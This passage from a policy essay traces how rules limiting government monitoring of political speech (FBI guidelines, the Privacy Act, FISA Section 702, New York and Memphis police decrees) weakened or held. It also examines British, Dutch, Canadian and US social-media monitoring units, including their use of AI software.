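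In 1995 the FBI relaxed its "reasonable indication" test without changing the wording. Agents had thought the test required evidence of an imminent crime. After the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, headquarters told them that the standard was much lower than probable cause, and that they could investigate groups that advocated violence if those groups were able to carry it out.

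### The case for loosening after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, were a stronger reason to change the rules. An agent who must have facts about a person before investigating will miss a plot that nobody has reported. Some FBI officials had worried since the 1970s that Levi's rules would stop them from collecting intelligence before a disaster. Caproni (2008), then the FBI's general counsel, made a later version of this case to the Senate in *Attorney General Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*. She said that new rules would be clearer and more uniform, and would help turn a law enforcement agency into one that also did domestic intelligence.

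The FBI's own testimony is evidence against this. In 1995, after two major bombings in just over two years, Director Louis Freeh told Congress that the guidelines already gave agents the authority and flexibility they needed. He wanted them to have more confidence in using that authority.

Attorney General John Ashcroft loosened the rules in May 2002. To detect terrorism, agents could now visit any place or event open to the public and search any publicly readable website or forum without a lead. This change bears most directly on online speech, since it let agents read people's posts without suspecting them of anything.

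Attorney General Michael Mukasey went further in 2008, when *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* added a new category, "assessments", alongside "predicated investigations". Agents may open an assessment with no factual predicate, as the ACLU's *Fact Sheet* (2008) objected. They need only an authorised purpose, such as preventing crime or protecting national security, and can then interview people, use informants and follow someone in public. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the FBI had opened about 82,000 assessments of people and groups in two years, and that about 3,300 had produced enough information to justify an investigation.

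An agent interested in the town would have needed facts about violence under the 1976 test, but under the 2008 rules, wanting to know whether a foreign state was behind the posts would probably be enough.

Members of Congress asked whether the FBI had investigated five advocacy groups and one individual for their views in the years just after the September 11 attacks. In a September 2010 report, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not find that the FBI had targeted the groups for their politics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010), however, agents had improperly opened investigations of Greenpeace and other groups and put some of their members on terrorist watch lists on "factually weak" evidence. Lawfare's *FBI Did Not Target Domestic Groups Based on 1st Amendment Activities* emphasises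 the finding on politics but adds that some of the investigations went on too long.

One of the incidents began when a supervisor in Pittsburgh sent a new agent to an anti-war event on the day after Thanksgiving because the office was quiet. The FBI later gave Congress a false explanation. The finding clears the FBI of the worst charge, but it did not help the people on the watch lists. The report could also criticise weak predicates only because the rules of the time required predicates. By 2010 agents could have opened some of the same inquiries as assessments, which did not require one.

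### The FBI since 2025

The current dispute is about whether officials follow even the looser rules. Jill Fields, a former supervisory analyst in the FBI's Los Angeles office, made a formal complaint to senators in October 2026. Her lawyers set it out in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026). She alleges that a colleague told her in early 2025 that Emil Bove, then acting deputy attorney general, had ordered the head of the office to investigate anyone protesting against immigration enforcement at federal buildings in the city. She also says supervisors discouraged staff from putting things in writing, and that reprisals forced her out after she objected.

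Her account of the order is a second-hand allegation. If it is accurate, the order broke the ban on investigating people solely for protected speech, the part of the guidelines that nobody had loosened.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump also signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence (NSPM-7). Defending Rights & Dissent, a civil-liberties group, argues in its briefing *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) that the memorandum treats left-wing opinions as a precursor to terrorism. It points out that the administration's 2026 counterterrorism strategy kept the left-wing categories of extremism and dropped the long-standing right-wing ones. A president can thus change whom the FBI looks at without changing the guidelines.

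Some newer rules are secret. In *The FBI Built Secret AI "Election" Investigation Rules*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Eddington (2026) asked Congress to make the FBI disclose the "triggers" in its rules on AI and election investigations. He acknowledged that the FBI may have good answers. Without the triggers, nobody outside the FBI can tell whether the rules require a factual predicate.

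### The Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, after the Watergate scandal. One clause, 5 U.S.C. § 552a(e)(7), comes close to forbidding the database in the town. It bars federal agencies from keeping any record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or that person authorises the record, or it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

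The last exception permits much of what the rule would otherwise prohibit, because courts have counted intelligence investigations as law enforcement. An agency that collected the 4,000 accounts to look for foreign interference would argue that all of them were pertinent until it had found the 40 fake ones.

Federal courts disagree about whether an agency can keep records like those on the other 3,960 accounts afterwards. In 2004 FBI staff wrote a memo about Antiwar.com, a news and opinion site that had posted an FBI document containing a list of names. The FBI did not go on to investigate the site, but it kept the memo. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete it, ruling that a record must be pertinent to law enforcement for as long as the agency holds it. An appeals court in Washington had decided in 1996 that a record only has to be pertinent when the agency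 makes it. The California ruling would require the agency to delete the residents' posts once analysts had cleared them, while the Washington ruling would let the agency keep them.

The clause has outlasted every version of the FBI guidelines because only Congress can change it. But it does not bind local police, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents, so foreign students and other visa holders cannot use it. A person also has to learn that a record exists before asking a court to remove it, and the Antiwar.com case did not end until 15 years after the memo.

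### FISA and the searches under Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) was Congress's main response to the interception of Americans' messages. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government had to show a special court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. A judge could not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of protected speech. FISA required a judge to apply this foreign link test before surveillance began, which is stricter than VIGINUM's arrangement.

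The test lasted 23 years in that form. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without orders from the court, and the public learned of it in December 2005. Officials argued that the court process was too slow for tracking terrorists who constantly changed phones and email accounts. Congress largely accepted this argument and in 2008 added Section 702, which lets agencies get foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual order for each target.

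FBI staff can search those messages, including the ones Americans sent, for an American's name without a warrant. The FBI's rule was that a search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an opinion of April 2022, published the following year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described how often staff had broken it:

- FBI staff searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.
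- They searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.
- An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence activities to meet the standard.

Press reports of the opinion put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000 between 2020 and early 2021.

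The donor search is the closest precedent for influence-operation detection in any of these programmes. The analyst had a plausible purpose and a lawfully collected database, but searched for more than 19,000 people's names when only eight of the search terms qualified. In the town, the ratio would be 40 in 4,000, which is better but still the same kind of problem.

The fixes seem to have worked, at least in reducing the number of searches. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI stopped its systems from including Section 702 data in searches by default, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. In 2024 Congress put several of these limits into law and banned searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime. By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. A single investigation of foreign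 hackers accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, so ordinary use fell less steeply than the totals suggest. The decline was still large, and much of it followed from the change to the default search setting.

Congress has not required a warrant. A House amendment to require one failed in 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212. In a ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one man's messages without a warrant.

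Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that members of both parties had helped defeat a temporary extension. Collection continues, however. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court approves collection for a year at a time and last did so in March, and that companies must keep handing over data until that approval runs out.

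In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objected that this would pass the law before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably reform it takes over. Opponents such as Goitein (2026), in the Brennan Center analysis *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, regard reform as overdue. The law's expiry date has given Congress regular chances to reconsider it, which the FBI guidelines never did, but has not yet stopped the surveillance.

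### New York

Cities had their own political intelligence units, and people who had been watched sued them. In New York, activists sued the police department (NYPD) in 1971 over its informers, infiltrators and files. The 1985 settlement became known as the Handschu guidelines, after the first named plaintiff, the lawyer Barbara Handschu. It allowed only one unit to investigate political activity, required specific facts before the unit could begin an investigation with covert surveillance, and created a three-member oversight body that included one civilian.

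After the 2001 attacks, the NYPD, the country's largest police force, asked the court to loosen the guidelines. It argued that confining this work to a single unit was "an operational handicap" when terrorism called for the whole force, and that the rules prevented cooperation with federal agencies. In 2003, about a year after Ashcroft changed the FBI's guidelines, the judge replaced the detailed instructions with the FBI's new guidelines and limited the oversight body to reviewing records.

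In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that the NYPD had been mapping Muslim neighbourhoods and recording what people said in cafés, mosques and student groups. A senior officer testified the next year that the mapping unit's work had never led to a terrorism investigation. The lawyers in the 1971 case, who were still entitled to act, asked the court to intervene in 2013. The judge, Charles Haight, rejected the first settlement in 2016 because it gave the proposed civilian member too little power, and approved a stronger version in 2017.

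The rules now require police to have information about possible crime at every level of investigation. The civilian representative attends monthly meetings of the committee that reviews each investigation, and can take an objection to the judge if police ignore it. In the *Seventh Annual Report of the Civilian Representative* (2026), Muhammad Faridi, the current representative, found that the NYPD met every deadline for approving and reviewing investigations from February 2024 to February 2025. He made no formal objections in that period.

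Perfect compliance is an improvement, since a city inspector general found in August 2016 that more than half of the investigations it examined had continued after their authorisation expired. But Faridi's figures measure compliance with procedure better than restraint. The number of new investigations rose by 17 per cent. Among terrorism enterprise investigations, the most serious type, those that closed had lasted nearly 11 years on average.

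Faridi also identified a gap that matters for AI tools. The committee sees a case only when police ask to open an investigation, after they already have a lead, but the NYPD uses outside companies' software before that point. The department told Faridi that its social media tools do not generate leads by themselves and that, as far as it knows, the algorithms do not single out particular groups. He concluded that the department does not know enough about the software to confirm this, partly because the companies treat the keywords as trade secrets.

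### Memphis

The Memphis decree of 1978 is stricter than the New York rules. It settled a lawsuit over a police unit that had kept files on residents' lawful political activity since 1965, and it bans the city from gathering "political intelligence" at all. It stayed in force for four decades, but few police officers seem to have known what was in it.

In 2017 activists and then the ACLU of Tennessee went back to court against the city of Memphis, which had kept a list of people who needed a police escort in City Hall. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis*, the plaintiffs said that police had bought software to search social media for "subversive" conversations. In its *Opinion and Order* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee found that the police had gathered political intelligence, shared it outside law enforcement,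 recorded who attended protests, and used a fake Facebook account named "Bob Smith" to befriend Black Lives Matter activists.

The judge did not find that officers had discriminated between viewpoints, and concluded that they violated the decree because the city had failed to teach it to them. This makes the case more worrying for anyone who trusts written criteria, because social media had made it easy for officers with no particular political motive to rebuild much of what the decree prohibited.

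The city first argued that the ACLU of Tennessee had no standing because it might not be the organisation that signed in 1978. Much of the trial concerned whether a local chapter had properly existed in the 1970s. If the city had won on standing, the case would have ended without a ruling on what "Bob Smith" had done.

The court ordered training and rules on the use of social media. Jones reported in *Judge says MPD did not comply with social media sanctions* that the judge later found police had not followed the new rules when they searched online during investigations. A decree with a city also does not settle what federal agents may do there. Lawyers accuse the Memphis Safe Task Force, a federally led anti-crime operation, of surveilling a resident who films its work, according to The Daily Memphian's *Task Force has targeted citizens, ACLU alleges*.

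### Which rules lasted

| Rule | How long it held in its original form | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI guidelines, 1976 | 7 years | Attorneys general rewrote them in 1983, 2002 and 2008 |
| Privacy Act clause, 1974 | Text unchanged | Courts interpreted the law-enforcement exception broadly |
| FISA, 1978 | 23 years | A secret presidential programme in 2001, then Section 702 in 2008 |
| Handschu guidelines, 1985 | 18 years | The court granted the city's request in 2003, then partly restored the limits in 2017 |
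| Memphis decree, 1978 | In force, but in breach by 2018 | The city did not teach it to its officers |

The FBI guidelines lasted the shortest time, and they were the only rules that the agency's own superiors could change without consulting anyone. VIGINUM's decree has a similar weakness, although the French government must consult outside bodies before changing it. The New York rules are the best example of limits that were restored after officials loosened them. New Yorkers had permanent lawyers, a judge who stayed with the case for more than 40 years and a court order that remained in force under every mayor. The NYCLU's *Federal Court releases Seventh Annual Report of Civilian Representative* (2026) quotes Haight's view that the people the order protects will exist for as long as the city does. Restoring the limits still took 14 years, and it began with a news agency's investigation.

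Terrorism drove most of the changes to the text of the rules, and the agencies' argument for them had some merit. It is a weaker reason to loosen rules on influence operations, because nobody dies when an agency misses 40 fake accounts in a debate about a data centre.

Almost all these rules also take effect when an official singles out a person, by opening a case, seeking a wiretap or typing a name into a database. A detection tool collects everyone's posts before that happens. The 1976 guidelines would have protected a resident from becoming the subject of an investigation, but they had no limit designed for a tool that gathers 4,000 accounts without any of them being investigated.

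## What British, Dutch and Canadian units did with domestic posts

Government units set up to counter disinformation search public posts by subject and read the results, without waiting for an official to single anyone out. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have all searched their own citizens' posts in recent years, and enough of the records are now public to test whether the work went beyond its purpose.

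### Britain during the pandemic

The British government first set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019, in the department responsible for culture and digital policy, and assigned it to Covid-19 in March 2020. No statute created the unit. Its pandemic brief covered both deliberate disinformation and the "inadvertent sharing of false information", so from the start it included people who repeated a mistake in good faith.

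The list of subjects then grew. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee’s Inquiry* (2024) mentions the May 2021 local elections, the COP26 climate summit, the Northern Ireland Assembly elections, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The submission is evidence to parliament from a civil-liberties group that campaigns against the unit. Staff and contractors monitored posts, wrote reports that circulated within government, and flagged some posts to platforms for possible removal. Logically, an AI company, received about £1.5 million for its part between 2020 and 2023.

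The contents of the reports caused the scandal. One from 2021, titled "Election Disinformation Report", included an interview in which Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, called the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a liar. Two others included tweets by Peter Tatchell, a human-rights campaigner. In one he shared an interview criticising the monarchy, and in the other he discussed the right to protest around the Queen's funeral.

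Critics of pandemic policy also appeared. Big Brother Watch names Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition; Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester and now prime minister; the former Conservative minister David Davis; the columnist Peter Hitchens; and Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine.

Big Brother Watch chose its examples to make a case, and a post that appeared in a report was not necessarily flagged. Some of its evidence concerns the Rapid Response Unit, a separate Cabinet Office team that circulated daily "social listening" reports and has since been closed by the government. But officials did circulate an MP's opinion of the prime minister's honesty around Whitehall under the heading of disinformation, though an opinion of that kind is not disinformation on any definition.

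A search for posts about vaccine certificates picks up critics even if nobody is looking for them. It returns posts by people who argue about the certificates, and the most prominent of those people are politicians, columnists and professors.

Some of the people concerned found out through subject access requests, which let anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them. Big Brother Watch published the results in January 2023. That June, its *More than half of the posts flagged for removal by the Government* (2023) reported Twitter's own figures on the unit's referrals between November 2020 and February 2023. Twitter had decided that 58 per cent of the posts broke none of its rules. The unit was right about roughly two posts in five, but the rules were very broad, and from April 2020 they covered harmful posts that went directly against official health guidance.

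### The rules after October 2023

In October 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). The junior minister Kanishka Narayan said in an answer that the new name reflected a revised remit focused on risks to public safety or national security. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes written parliamentary questions, reproduces the answer in *National Security Online Information Team* (2025).

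Big Brother Watch obtained the team's draft data-protection and compliance policy in April 2024, after freedom-of-information requests and an intervention by the information regulator. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) sets out the main rules:

- Staff may read only publicly accessible posts.
- They must search for content and not for individuals, although the same person may turn up in their searches repeatedly.
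- They need a minister's agreement for sustained monitoring of a disinformation narrative. They sought it for Covid-19 and for the war in Ukraine.
- They may not flag content from journalists, political parties, parliamentarians or elected officials to platforms.
- Any collection must serve an "identifiable and legitimate policy objective" of the department.

These are real limits, and the second would stop an official from continuously monitoring a named critic, as the CIA's Operation CHAOS did to thousands of Americans. In a March 2025 answer published on Parallel Parliament, another minister, Feryal Clark, cited the "blanket ban" on referring journalists' and politicians' posts as proof that the team protects free expression.

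Yet the policy would have prevented few of the reports that caused the trouble. It bans only referrals to platforms, so a search could still find Lucas's interview and a report could still include it. Ministers had agreed to the Covid-19 monitoring, and Heneghan and Davis were criticising them. The ban would not protect the town's residents at all, because it covers only journalists and elected politicians.

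The team's collection also has a wide legal basis. *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), the privacy notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, relies on data-protection law that lets a public body process personal data when its function requires it. The notice describes the function as that of the department responsible for addressing disinformation online. In October 2025 an MP asked what statute the team worked under. Narayan's reply, also on Parallel Parliament, described the team's purpose and its accountability to ministers but named no statute. British ministers can generally set up a team without one, so its absence does not make the work unlawful, but it does mean that parliament has never voted on the team's limits.

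The notice is stricter about how long data is kept. The department typically keeps raw samples of posts for up to three months and finished products for no more than two years, and it removes names from shared material where possible. These rules give the 260 residents who copied a sentence more protection than anything French officials described to deputies, but they also make the team harder to check. Big Brother Watch expects fewer people to learn from a subject access request that they were in a report, and its lawyers advised that a court challenge had little or no chance without someone who could show that the team had affected them.

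A request about the 2024 general election shows the same effect. In January 2025 someone asked for the reports that Crisp Thinking, a contractor, had written for the team in the week beginning 24 June 2024, less than a fortnight before polling day. The department had already deleted all but one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates both data protection and freedom of information, upheld the redactions in the remaining report because it concerned suspected foreign interference (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025). The ICO had also looked into the unit's handling of personal data and closed the matter in 2024 without a full investigation (ICO, 2024).

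### Did the flagging stop?

The reported fall in flagging is the best evidence that exposure changed the unit's behaviour. The unit flagged 779 items to platforms in 2020 and 785 in 2021, according to figures in the online magazine UnHerd (2024). By 2023 the number was 35. Big Brother Watch credits its own investigation for the fall, but the end of the pandemic is at least as good an explanation, since the posts the unit had raised with Twitter were about Covid-19 and vaccines.

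Later figures also make the fall look less permanent. The ICO's notice lists 180 referrals for 2024, about five times the 2023 number but less than a quarter of the 2021 number. Ten of the 180 came in June, during the election campaign. The department first refused to disclose that figure on national security grounds, then released it nine months after the request.

Riots followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. False claims about the killer's identity spread online, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. A ministerial answer that October, on Streetguide's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), confirmed that the team's remit included false information arising from the unrest. The riots are the government's strongest case for looking at domestic posts, because people were in physical danger whether or not there was a foreign link.

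It is also where the remit is hardest to contain. *Britain's expanding censorship machine* (Attenborough, August 2025), written for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, describes emails released by the chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee in which British officials warned platforms that certain posts were "exacerbating tensions". Accurate complaints about policing can exacerbate tensions, as can false rumours about a murderer.

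### The AI platform

The department was buying software that could process more posts while the team was flagging fewer. Faculty, a London AI company, had a year-long contract worth £1.3 million from April 2022 for technical work on disinformation. After the scandal and the change of name, Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts, records £2,344,378 to Faculty for the year from February 2024 to develop the Counter-Disinformation Platform further, keep it running, host its data and pay for its computing.

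The government also calls the platform the Counter Disinformation Data Platform. It can search for foreign interference, detect deepfakes and analyse narratives on social media, according to a Telegraph story partly reproduced in *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025). Faculty's head, Warner (2025), defended the work in *Fighting back against online foreign interference*, arguing that hostile states flood platforms with disinformation and that Western democratic values are worth protecting.

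In a January 2026 answer, Narayan said that Faculty developed the software and a company called the Global Strategy Network analysed narratives in public posts (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). The Global Strategy Network's contract was worth £1,197,500 for about nine months, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

What users search for determines whether the platform watches foreign operators or British opinion. When someone requested the papers on the platform's scope, DSIT's *Response* (2024) released several contracts but withheld in full the discovery report and the operating model, which might have settled the question. The department argued that hostile actors could use the details to refine their methods. That is a fair reason to withhold detection thresholds but a weak one for hiding which subjects the tool covers. VIGINUM, by contrast,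 has published a long account of its own methods. The privacy notice rules out profiling and automated decisions about individuals, but outsiders cannot check this.

### After the department closed

When Burnham's government abolished NSOIT's department in July 2026, its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned the "levers" on online safety and false information to the enlarged culture department but did not mention NSOIT. The team therefore seems to belong in the culture department, where it began.

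On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that security chiefs would begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" attacks by hostile states. Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was leading the work and that nobody had yet explained what powers the centre would have or what disruption would mean. The centre could absorb work now spread across several departments, or become the single body with wider powers that RUSI's researchers had proposed.

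The centre's stated purpose is narrower than NSOIT's. *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the centre but warned that it leaves domestic misinformation untouched. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". Hurfurt (2026), who runs investigations at Big Brother Watch, quotes and doubts that assurance in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, pointing to the army's 77th Brigade, an information-warfare unit. The public was told that the brigade's pandemic work was internationally focused, but it later emerged that soldiers had monitored posts by British citizens.

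### The Dutch army and the counter-terrorism coordinator

The Dutch army opened its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to track the pandemic's effects on the country. Its analysts gathered public posts and news, and their reports covered disinformation and groups opposing the government's Covid-19 measures. The newspaper NRC revealed the work in November 2020, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted it that month.

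The army defended the centre as an experiment that used open sources and was meant to help the authorities in a crisis. But the Dutch armed forces need a specific legal basis to operate at home, and the statute that lets the military intelligence service collect personal data does not cover an army information centre. The defence ministry's data protection officer found that the centre had processed personal data without a legal basis. An independent commission led by the law professor Jan Brouwer reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

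A second Dutch case involved a civilian office, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) in the justice ministry. The NCTV coordinates other agencies and writes threat assessments, but it is not an intelligence service. In April 2021 the newspaper NRC reported that NCTV staff had followed activists, politicians and religious figures on social media for years, sometimes through fake accounts, and had shared reports about them with other bodies.

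The government argued that nobody can assess threats to the country without reading what people write online. The justice minister, Ferd Grapperhaus, accepted that the office needed a better legal basis, and in November 2021 the government sent parliament a bill to provide one. The bill would let the office process personal data to analyse trends and threats, but not to investigate particular people or organisations.

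The rule resembles the British one on searching for content, but Dutch legislators could debate and amend it. The scandal ended with a legal power to do part of what the office had been doing without one. That may still be the better outcome, because ministers cannot rewrite a statute on their own the way American attorneys general rewrote the FBI's guidelines.

### Canada's soldiers and police

In April 2020 the command that runs Canadian military operations planned information operations to accompany its pandemic deployment. The planners wanted to discourage civil disobedience and reinforce the government's messages. The chief of the defence staff, General Jonathan Vance, stopped the plan within weeks. Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, investigated and found that the planners had borrowed methods designed for foreign populations and had begun without the government's approval, the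 Ottawa Citizen reported in September 2021.

The newspaper also reported that a military intelligence team had collected public posts about Black Lives Matter in Ontario. The forces said commanders needed to know about anything that might affect troops working in the province's care homes, a standard that almost any large protest would meet. In June 2021 the acting chief of the defence staff and the ministry's most senior civil servant acknowledged that mistakes in domestic operations and training had eroded public confidence.

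Project Wide Awake, run by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), used the same kind of software, though it did not focus on disinformation. The news site The Tyee described the programme in 2019. Police searched social media and other online sources with commercial tools, which later included Babel X, a product that gathers data from many places. The RCMP said in its defence that it used open-source information to prevent and investigate crime, which is a police force's job.

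The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, reported on the project in February 2024. He found that the RCMP had not done enough to check that its suppliers had collected their data lawfully, and had told the public too little about what it gathered. The finding is relevant to every government that buys monitoring from a company, because a police force with a sound purpose and statutory authority can still hold data it should not have received.

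### Which features went with overreach

The NCTV is a clear example of mission creep, because an office meant to coordinate began collecting information itself. The British unit fits fairly well, since it covered more subjects over time and its reports shifted from falsehoods to criticism. The Dutch army centre and the Canadian military plan do not fit, because their staff exceeded their authority from the first weeks. Like the Church Committee's cases, these are known because they were exposed, so they do not show how often such units go wrong.

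The most common feature of these cases is the lack of a specific legal basis. The Dutch centre and the NCTV had none, the Canadian planners relied on doctrine meant for operations abroad, and the British unit still has only data-protection law and ministers' instructions. The RCMP had ample authority, yet Dufresne found fault with what it collected, so a statute seems necessary but not sufficient.

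Defining the work by subject made units more likely to pick up posts by lawful critics. Analysts looking for "Covid-19 disinformation" have to read the wider debate about Covid-19. A VIGINUM analyst would have found no foreign actor or artificial amplification to report in Lucas's interview. The British rule on searching for content protects individuals from being pursued, but it also means that posts are collected by subject.

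British officials circulated their reports to departments whose policies were criticised in the posts, so a minister could receive a summary of the opposition's arguments labelled as a threat. The Dutch army and the Canadian planners were also working on the public's response to their own governments' measures.

Three of the cases date from the spring of 2020, when officials responding to emergencies thought acting quickly mattered more than having the authority to act. The Dutch and Canadian militaries dropped their projects after someone with the power to stop them objected. Ministers supported the British unit throughout, and after its scandal it had a new name, a written policy and a larger software budget.

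## AI monitoring of critics and immigrants in the United States

American agencies have more power over speakers than the British unit, which could do little beyond asking a platform to remove a post. Since 2025 they have cancelled visas, begun deportations and demanded users' names because of what people published. Most of the American programmes were not looking for influence operations, but they show what can happen to people like the town's 260 residents when the office that holds the database can also act against them.

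### Portland and the Postal Service

In the summer of 2020, under the first Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office collected social media posts about the racial-justice protests in Portland, Oregon. Some demonstrators had attacked a federal courthouse, so the department had a real security problem. But the office's staff also compiled background reports on protesters, which they called "baseball cards," and circulated intelligence reports on two journalists who had published leaked documents from the office, Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare and Mike Baker of the New York Times. After the Washington Post revealed the reports on the journalists, the acting secretary, Chad Wolf, stopped such reports and reassigned the office's head, Brian Murphy.

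Department lawyers reviewed the episode in January 2021, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon later made their report public. They found that inexperienced staff with little training had done much of the collecting. Murphy had also pressed analysts to blame the violence on antifa, a loose left-wing movement, without supporting intelligence.

The Postal Service's covert online programme became public three months into Joe Biden's presidency, when Yahoo News obtained the March 2021 bulletin on posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G. The bulletin acknowledged that there was no intelligence to suggest the threats were genuine. Yahoo News later reported that postal inspectors ran keyword searches with software from Zignal Labs. The immigration agency ICE later bought the company's product too.

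Postal inspectors may investigate only matters connected with the mail or with the Postal Service's staff and property. In 2022 the service's inspector general found that some of the keyword searches from early 2021 had exceeded that authority because the search terms were unrelated to the mail, though managers disagreed. The rule required a link to the mail, much as VIGINUM's decree requires a foreign link, but the software let inspectors search for any term.

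### Catch and Revoke

The State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" on 6 March 2025 to cancel the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, described part of how it worked in sworn testimony in a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). He said a "Tiger Team" of analysts wrote reports on student protesters. Most of the names they started from came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists students and academics it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews, rather than from an AI tool. The team worked through more than 5,000 names and reported on between 100 and 200 people.

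There is less evidence about the programme's use of AI. Axios reported in March 2025 that it included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by three labour unions, relies on that report and others like it to allege that the government uses automated tools to look for disfavoured views among all visa holders. The unions argue that the tools can process the posts of all 55 million visa holders. Even if they can, that doesn't show that anyone has run such a search.

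According to the complaint, DHS analysts send some of their reports to the State Department, whose officials also search for posts. Those officials can revoke a person's visa or find that the person's presence might have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences" for the country. Either decision allows DHS to arrest and detain the person and begin deportation.

The State Department revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls for action over Gaza. Agents arrested her on the street in March 2025, and she spent more than six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release. That October the department revoked six foreigners' visas over their comments on the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist.

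The State Department also checks visa applicants' social media, under a policy it has announced publicly. It made the checks mandatory for all student and exchange visa applicants in June 2025, after a trial with people travelling to Harvard, and extended them to applicants for H-1B skilled worker visas and their families in December.

Officials justify this by saying that a visa is a privilege. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, wrote in March 2025 that people who "advocate for violence and terrorism" should lose it. Governments have wide powers over who may enter and stay, and few people would object to expelling someone who recruits for Hamas. The problem is how far officials stretch the word "terrorism". The unions took testimony by John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, to mean that the department could count calls for an arms embargo on Israel as support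 for terrorism. Judge William Young, who heard Armstrong and Hatch testify, ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting pro-Palestinian non-citizens for their speech.

### United Auto Workers v. State Department

The three unions, which represent car workers, communications workers and teachers, sued in New York in October 2025. All three have non-citizen members at universities. They say that members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and given up union positions. They asked the court to stop the monitoring and declare it unlawful under the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency action.

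The U.S. government (2026) asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the case. It argued that an order against the programme would interfere with immigration enforcement, contrary to three provisions of immigration law, and that the unions lacked standing. Hellerstein refused on 1 October 2026. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, he held that the unions could sue for their own losses and on behalf of their members, and that his court had jurisdiction.

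Hellerstein did not decide whether the programme exists in the form the unions describe or whether it breaks the law, and he did not order the government to stop anything. The government's motion challenged only the court's power to hear the case, so he did not have to say whether the unions' allegations, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, called the ruling "a win for free speech" in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, but so far the win concerns only who may sue. The case could still become the best source of evidence about the programme, because the unions can now seek internal records, which might show how much of the selection is done by software.

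### ICE and its critics

The evidence about ICE is stronger because much of it comes from the agency's own contracts. In February 2025 the Intercept reported that ICE was looking for contractors to search the internet for threats to its staff and offices. According to Townhall, a conservative site, the agency cited a two-year rise in "external threat activity" against its leaders, employees and buildings.

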